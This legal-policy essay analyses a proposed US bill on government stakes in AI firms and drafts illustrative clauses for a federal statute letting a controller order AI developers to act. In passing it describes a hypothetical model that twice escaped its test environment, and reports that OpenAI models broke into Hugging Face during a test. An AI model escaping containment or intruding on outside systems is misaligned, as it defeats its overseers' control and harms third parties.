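The commission's independence from the president is also doubtful. Under the bill, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Collins v. Yellen*, the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Courts might uphold the protection for a seven-member commission, but if they struck it down, the president could dismiss commissioners who refused to vote the shares as the White House wanted.

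### The bill after the November elections

As of August 2026, S. 4825 had one sponsor, and the Senate had not acted on it since referring it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, 2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, which does not handle taxes. He has promised to bring back a different AI bill in January, one that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

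If he revives S. 4825, it will need a House version, because the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House of Representatives. It would also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Democrats could avoid the filibuster through the special procedure for budget bills, but Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. The stock tax might qualify, but the fiduciary clause and the liability bar probably would not. Without them, the government's directors would owe the same duties under state law as the other directors.

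President Trump would still have to sign the bill. He has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, but nothing suggests that he would accept a 50 percent stake.

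## How the displacement clauses of a control statute could be written

S. 4825 would override AI companies' charters and change some directors' duties, but it does not mention private contracts, charities, a federal forum or an end date. A fuller control statute would need about eight clauses to deal with state law. The indented wording below is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

One example can test them all. Suppose Congress creates a federal controller who can give AI developers written orders, but leaves the developers' boards in place. Suppose also that OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial software. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halts the model's release because it twice escaped its test environment. The controller then learns that a foreign government is about to attack the power grid, and orders OpenAI's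 PBC to give the model to grid operators within seven days.

Both sides have a reasonable case. The committee is also within its rights, because its agreement with the California Attorney General confirms that it can halt a model even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow a release.

All eight clauses depend on what counts as a written order. The statute should require the controller to sign each order, cite the section that authorizes it, state exactly what the company must do and set an expiry date. A phone call or a hint would not count, so a board that acted on one would have only its ordinary defenses.

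### Clause 1: charters, bylaws and private contracts

A displacement clause could read, "A company shall carry out a written order despite anything in its charter, its bylaws, an agreement among shareholders, or a contract that lets another person approve or halt its actions. No one may use voting rights to remove a director for obeying the order. These documents stay in force in every matter the order leaves open."

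A clause that overrode only charters and other "governing documents" might not cover the committee's approval right, which comes from a contract between the PBC and the Foundation. A court would probably decide that a valid order overrides the contract, but the PBC might need that ruling within seven days. The Foundation could also use its Class N stock to remove every PBC director who was willing to obey. The replacements would have to obey too, but changing the board could take all seven days.

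Congress went further in a 2008 mortgage statute, which lets a conservator transfer the assets of a company in default without anyone's approval or consent. With a similar power, the controller could copy the model to a federal data center without dealing with the committee.

The Foundation would object that it kept the approval right in the 2025 restructuring for exactly the case where someone powerful wants a model that the committee considers unsafe. The last sentence of the clause partly addresses this objection. If the order specifies who must receive the model and when, but not how OpenAI should monitor it, the committee could still insist on monitoring that causes no delay. But the controller could prevent this by writing a more detailed order.

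### Clause 2: a federal duty in place of state duties

The clause could read, "When carrying out a written order, directors and officers must inform themselves of the risks, warn the controller in writing of any serious danger, and take no personal benefit. These duties replace all state-law duties concerning the same act. If a person meets these duties, no court may require that person to pay damages or a penalty, or remove that person from office, for obeying an order before a court suspended it."

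The clause needs the word "replace" because the U.S. Supreme Court treated the federal duty in *Atherton* as only a floor, which left stricter state duties in force. The Court also wrote that "no one doubts" Congress's power to make rules for such cases. The clause covers removal from office as well, because Congress barred only damages and penalties in section 707 of the Defense Production Act. It should name the directors of a charity that controls the company, since the order would not be addressed to them.

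In the example, the PBC's directors read the committee's report on the first day, send it to the controller with their own warning, and deploy the model on the seventh. They have met the federal duty, even though their charter tells them to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety questions. A director who secretly owned part of the firm installing the model would have no protection.

If the statute protects directors who obey government orders, obeying could always be their safest choice, and a board might not challenge an order that its lawyers considered illegal. Congress could withhold the protection from directors who obey a plainly unlawful order. That would bring back some uncertainty, which seems acceptable when nobody can undo a deployment.

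Replacing the directors' duties could also leave nobody responsible for the decision to deploy. The U.S. Congress gave conservators of national banks the same duties as directors, with some exceptions. A control statute could likewise make the controller owe the company a duty of care. A controller who overrode the committee without reading its report would breach that duty. Congress would also need to waive the government's immunity before the company could recover money for the breach.

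### Clause 3: derivative claims

> *This wording is illustrative.* If an order harms a company, the company's claims over that harm pass to a claims trustee. A federal court appoints the trustee, and the controller cannot dismiss the trustee. Shareholders may still bring derivative suits against directors who benefited personally. Anyone may still sue in their own name over a violation of the Constitution or to seek compensation for property the government has taken.

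Unless the statute transfers shareholders' claims to someone else, shareholders could attack each order indirectly by suing over the board's decision to obey it. The succession clause for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as the Department of Justice reads it, would prevent such suits, but it gives the claims to the agency that shareholders blame. Giving them to a separate trustee would avoid that conflict of interest.

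Suppose the controller's contractor installs the model badly, part of the grid shuts down, and the PBC loses $4 billion in business. The trustee could sue the contractor or seek compensation from the government without asking the controller. The Foundation could bring its own claim for losing its approval right, because that right never belonged to the PBC.

Letting one trustee read classified files would be safer for secrecy than letting every shareholder with a large enough stake ask for them. Government lawyers would still dislike having a trustee who could use those files to sue the government over an emergency decision. Shareholders might worry that a trustee with no money at risk would settle for too little, so the court should have to approve any settlement.

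The clause would also lead to disputes over which claims arose from an order. If the PBC's directors failed to charge for the model, the trustee could say the order caused the loss, and shareholders could say the directors did. The statute should let the federal court decide such disputes before both sides spend years litigating the same claim.

### Clause 4: a right to be free of conflicting state duties

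The clauses could read, "A company, a charity that controls it, and their directors and officers have a federal right to carry out a written order free of any state-law requirement, penalty or liability that would prevent, delay or punish compliance. They may withhold classified information from a state. The United States shall compensate anyone who loses a claim for damages because of this right."

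This wording gives the company a right because, after *Murphy*, it is risky to copy the 2008 ban on state inquiries in the U.S. Code's *Preemption* (2017) section. The U.S. Supreme Court also struck down a related ban on private betting schemes in that case, because Congress had meant the ban to work together with the invalid command to the states. A drafter should therefore add a severability clause, an instruction to courts to keep the rest of the statute if they strike down one part.

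California's AI safety law, SB 53, is one reason OpenAI would want this right. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI can face penalties under it for not following its own Frontier Governance Framework. If the framework called for three weeks of testing and the controller set an earlier deadline, the PBC could not finish the tests in time. The clause would give it a defense for skipping the remaining tests, but not for skipping a safeguard it had time to apply.

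A similar rule has worked poorly for airline passengers. The Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023) describes a letter that 38 state attorneys general sent to Congress in August 2022. They argued that the Department of Transportation did not adequately protect passengers, and asked Congress to let states enforce consumer protection laws against airlines. The gap in protection could be worse for AI, because the federal government would itself have ordered the conduct that hurt people. The last sentence of the clause is meant to fill that gap, though Congress might refuse to promise unlimited compensation.

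### Clause 5: three choices for charitable assets

The Foundation's assets include the Class N stock and its ordinary shares in the PBC. Not For Private Gain valued the ordinary shares at close to $200 billion in September 2026. Under paragraph 13 of California's agreement, the Foundation can also use the PBC's research, models and staff without paying, as far as its mission reasonably requires. A control statute could suspend state supervision of these assets, move it to a federal court, or leave it in place with limits.

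Suspension would be the simplest:

> *Illustrative wording:* While a written order is in force, a charity that controls the company may decline any demand that a state officer makes as a supervisor of charities, and has a complete defense to any suit that a state officer brings in that role.

The controller could then issue the grid order without telling either state. But the suspension would also cover decisions unrelated to the grid. If the Foundation's directors gave the Treasury $10 billion in shares to please the controller, neither attorney general could sue until the order ended. At least the states would not have to renegotiate their conditions, because paragraph 27 lets California's agreement end only if both parties consent in writing.

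Congress could instead give the supervision to a federal judge:

The clause on charitable assets could read, "While a written order is in force, only the federal court may supervise the charity's assets. The court may change their use only if the order makes the charity's purpose impossible or impracticable, and then only to the nearest available purpose."

This would give the charity an independent supervisor, but cy pres is unsuited to the grid order. Courts use it when a charitable purpose has failed, and the Foundation could still pursue its mission after the PBC handed over one model. A judge also lacks the staff that an attorney general's office has to check the Foundation's grants and its directors' conflicts of interest. Cy pres would be more useful after a permanent takeover. If the government bought the whole PBC, the Foundation would have a lot of money and no AI company, and a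 judge might have to decide what its mission now required. Even then, the judge could well conclude that funding safety research was close enough to the original purpose that no change was needed.

Or Congress could keep state supervision but prevent it from delaying an order:

An illustrative clause could read: "State law continues to govern the charity. The controller shall notify the attorneys general who supervise it before an order takes effect or, in an emergency, within 48 hours afterwards. The attorneys general may ask the federal court to set compensation, add conditions that protect the charity's purpose, or suspend an unlawful order. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it."

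In the example, California and Delaware would receive notice of the order during the first few days. They could not veto it, but they might persuade the court to require grid operators to run the model on computers with no internet connection. That would reduce the risk that worried the committee, possibly without causing any delay. The clause does not commandeer the states, since their attorneys general could ignore the notice.

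The main weakness of a notice-and-hearing clause is that a notice sent after an emergency deployment may come too late to affect the deployment. The clause would still let the states protect the Foundation's money and argue over what happens next. Notice and a hearing therefore look like the best general rule, with cy pres reserved for permanent takeovers. Suspension is hard to justify for more than a few days.

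### How much state oversight to keep

Supporters of full displacement can point out that California gets 21 days' notice of a change of control, while the controller has seven days to protect the grid. The detailed notices and quarterly meetings in California's agreement also make secrets harder to keep.

A single federal rule would also be easier to follow. Without one, if the controller sent the same order to OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft, their directors would have to consider the corporate law of at least three states, and OpenAI's directors would also have to consider two states' supervision of charities.

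A state attorney general who fought a federal order might partly be protecting the state's economy or preparing to run for governor. The opening paragraphs of California's agreement mention the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created, its economic benefit to the state of more than $1 billion a year, and the tax revenue it will generate.

It is also unclear how much of the mission is left to protect. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delayed models weakens that criticism. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and a controller with a federal testing team might understand the model better than they do.

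The best argument for keeping the states involved is that the president cannot dismiss their attorneys general. The controller and the US attorney general would both answer to the president, and the clauses above would stop shareholders and the Foundation from blocking an order. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, by the technology trade group NetChoice, warns that a federal stake would give officials "backdoor remote control over the outputs" of AI models. The paper argues against federal ownership rather than for state oversight. But if Congress took control anyway, someone outside the federal government should be able to object to an order from the controller that OpenAI make ChatGPT favor the president's party, since that order would have no legitimate need for speed or secrecy.

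People under pressure to keep going can also misjudge a danger. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test of its models on June 27, 2026, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The models later broke into Hugging Face. A controller preparing for an attack on the grid could make a similar mistake. State oversight did not prevent the break-in, but state attorneys general can demand an explanation that a federal controller might prefer not to give.

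On balance, the need for speed and secrecy is a good reason to stop states from delaying an urgent order, but a much weaker reason to stop them from examining it later.

Some critics would object to drafting displacement clauses at all. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against both full and partial federal ownership and prefers broad taxes or regulations that apply generally. On that view, careful clauses only make a bad policy work more smoothly. But Congress could pass a control statute within days of a crisis, and if nobody had drafted narrow clauses beforehand, it would probably copy broad ones from banking law.

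### Clause 6: saving unrelated state law

A clause limiting the displacement could read, "This Act displaces state law only as the preceding clauses provide. State law on taxes, employment, fraud, crime, contracts, personal injury and directors' duties otherwise remains in force. Each order shall list the state requirements that the controller knows the order displaces."

This clause would keep a court from deciding that Congress had displaced all state law on AI companies. An OpenAI engineer could still sue for unpaid wages, and shareholders could still sue directors who overpaid for an office building. The clause's first sentence would also keep the list of saved laws from undoing the second clause, which replaces directors' state-law duties for acts the government orders.

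Courts would still have to decide when a state law obstructs an order. In *Atherton*'s account, the Supreme Court in 1870 displaced state laws only when they prevented national banks from "discharging their duties to the government." That is a sensible test, but some cases would be close. For example, if the model exposed grid workers' personal records, state law might require the PBC to tell them, while the order required it to keep the deployment secret. The company might be able to notify the workers without identifying the software responsible, in which case the state law should stand.

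The list of displaced laws would spare the company some of this guesswork. A controller in a hurry might list too many laws, so a court should be able to strike some from the list without suspending the rest of the order.

### Clause 7: a federal forum

> *Illustrative wording:* Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., may decide whether an order is valid or hear claims over compliance with it. If asked to suspend an order, the court shall rule before the deadline for obeying it. Other state-law claims stay in the state courts.

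Without this clause, the grid order could produce three lawsuits at once. A shareholder might sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, California might go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, as its agreement provides, and the PBC might challenge the order in federal court. If one judge forbade the deployment and another refused to forbid it, the directors would not know what to do until an appeals court ruled.

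The mortgage statute gives a company 30 days to challenge a conservator, which would be too long for an order with a seven-day deadline. It also lets the company sue in either its home district or Washington, which would encourage developers to look for the more sympathetic judge. A drafter should also leave out the statute's ban on court orders that restrain the conservator, because damages alone would not bring back a model.

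Delaware's judges could reasonably object that they know corporate law better than federal judges do, and states might expect a federal court to defer to the government on security. A federal judge can ask the Delaware Supreme Court to answer an unsettled question of Delaware law, but the answer would probably take more than a week. The clause reduces these concerns by leaving self-dealing and other ordinary disputes to state judges. In many cases it has to, because the Constitution lets Congress send a dispute between citizens of the same state to federal court only if it involves federal law or another listed federal interest.

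### Clause 8: an end date

> The statute could read, "The controller's power to issue or extend orders ends after two years unless Congress renews it. When an order ends, the state duties, approval rights and supervision that it displaced apply again to later conduct, and the controller shall return or destroy any copies of the model. Time limits on state-law claims stop running while this Act, or secrecy under it, prevents anyone from suing. Directors remain protected for having obeyed orders."

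When the grid order expired, the committee's halt would take effect again. The PBC would have to take the model back from the grid operators or persuade the committee to approve it. Without this clause, the PBC might argue that the approval right had ended for good when the order overrode it.

Pausing the time limits would protect people who could not know they had a claim. Delaware ordinarily allows three years to sue for a breach of fiduciary duty. If Congress renewed the statute and the order stayed secret for four years, the time to sue a Foundation director who had taken a bribe to support the order could run out before anyone saw the evidence. Under the mortgage statute, filing a claim with the receiver counts as starting a lawsuit, but that helps only people who already know about their claim. Congress has good authority for an automatic pause, because the Supreme Court in *Stewart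 v. Kahn* (1871) upheld a Civil War law that paused time limits in state as well as federal courts.

An end date may have little effect in practice. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Defense Production Act since 1950, and by the time the grid order expired, the operators might depend on the model. A long pause would also be hard on honest directors, who could face suits after witnesses had forgotten the events and the company had lost its records. A final limit of perhaps ten years, with an exception for cases where someone had deliberately hidden the evidence, would help them.

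### The grid order under three statutes

The table compares two simpler statutes with one that contains these eight clauses and gives the states notice and a hearing. The "silent" statute lets the controller issue orders but does not mention state law. The "immunity-only" statute adds a rule that people are not liable for damages or penalties for obeying the orders. All three columns assume that the order is valid.

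| | Silent statute | Immunity-only statute | All eight clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC board | Must deploy the model, and must rely on general preemption and Delaware law if someone sues | Must deploy, and owes no damages for doing so | Must deploy after warning the controller; state duties still cover what the order leaves open |
| Nonprofit board | Could try to replace PBC directors who obey; still owes duties to the mission | Same, but probably owes no damages if it stands aside | Cannot remove directors for obeying; must still protect the charity's assets |
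| Committee's contractual approval right | Gives way to the order, though the PBC may need a court to confirm it | Same, but the Foundation cannot collect damages for breach of contract | Gives way at once, survives for safeguards the order leaves open, and returns when the order ends |
| Shareholder suit | Can go ahead in Delaware, but should fail if it challenges only the decision to obey | Cannot win damages for obeying; requests for records continue | Trustee takes over the company's claims about the order; shareholders can sue over self-dealing and takings |
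| Attorney general's suit | Can seek records or the removal of Foundation directors, but is weak if they only obeyed | Same, without damages or penalties | Can seek compensation, conditions or suspension in federal court; ordinary supervision continues |

The immunity-only statute would give directors most of the financial protection they want but would do little to settle the dispute between the controller and the committee. The PBC could still spend much of the week finding out whether it had to obey the halt.

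The results would change if the PBC deployed the model on the fourth day and the court struck the order down as invalid on the sixth. Under the silent statute, the committee's halt would have applied all along, so the Foundation could sue the PBC for breaking their contract. The immunity-only statute would block damages if it covered invalid orders, as section 707 does. Under the eight clauses, directors who had given the required warning would keep their protection for the first six days, and the PBC would then have to withdraw the model. None of the three statutes could recover a copy that a grid operator had already lost control of.
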